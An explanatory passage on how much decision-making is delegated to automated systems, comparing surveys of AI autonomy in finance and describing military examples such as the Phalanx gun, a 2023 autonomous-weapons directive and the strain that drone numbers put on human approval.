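Two surveys of AI in finance give different pictures of its autonomy, partly because one counted uses of AI and the other counted firms. A 2024 Bank of England survey, reported in The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, found some automated decision-making in 55 percent of AI uses but fully autonomous decisions in only 2 percent. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62 percent of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93 percent of those firms gave the agents autonomy. A firm could be included in that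 93 percent because one agent answers customers' questions without approval.

Armed forces delegated some tactical decisions to machines long before modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. A 2023 US Defense Department directive required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it did not require a person to approve every shot.

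The number of decisions, as well as their speed, puts pressure on military oversight. Gwern's essay describes how the US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its growing number of drones, and says there were signs that the pilots' approval was becoming a formality. A commander who has time to consider one strike carefully may not have time to consider 100 in a day, even if none is urgent.
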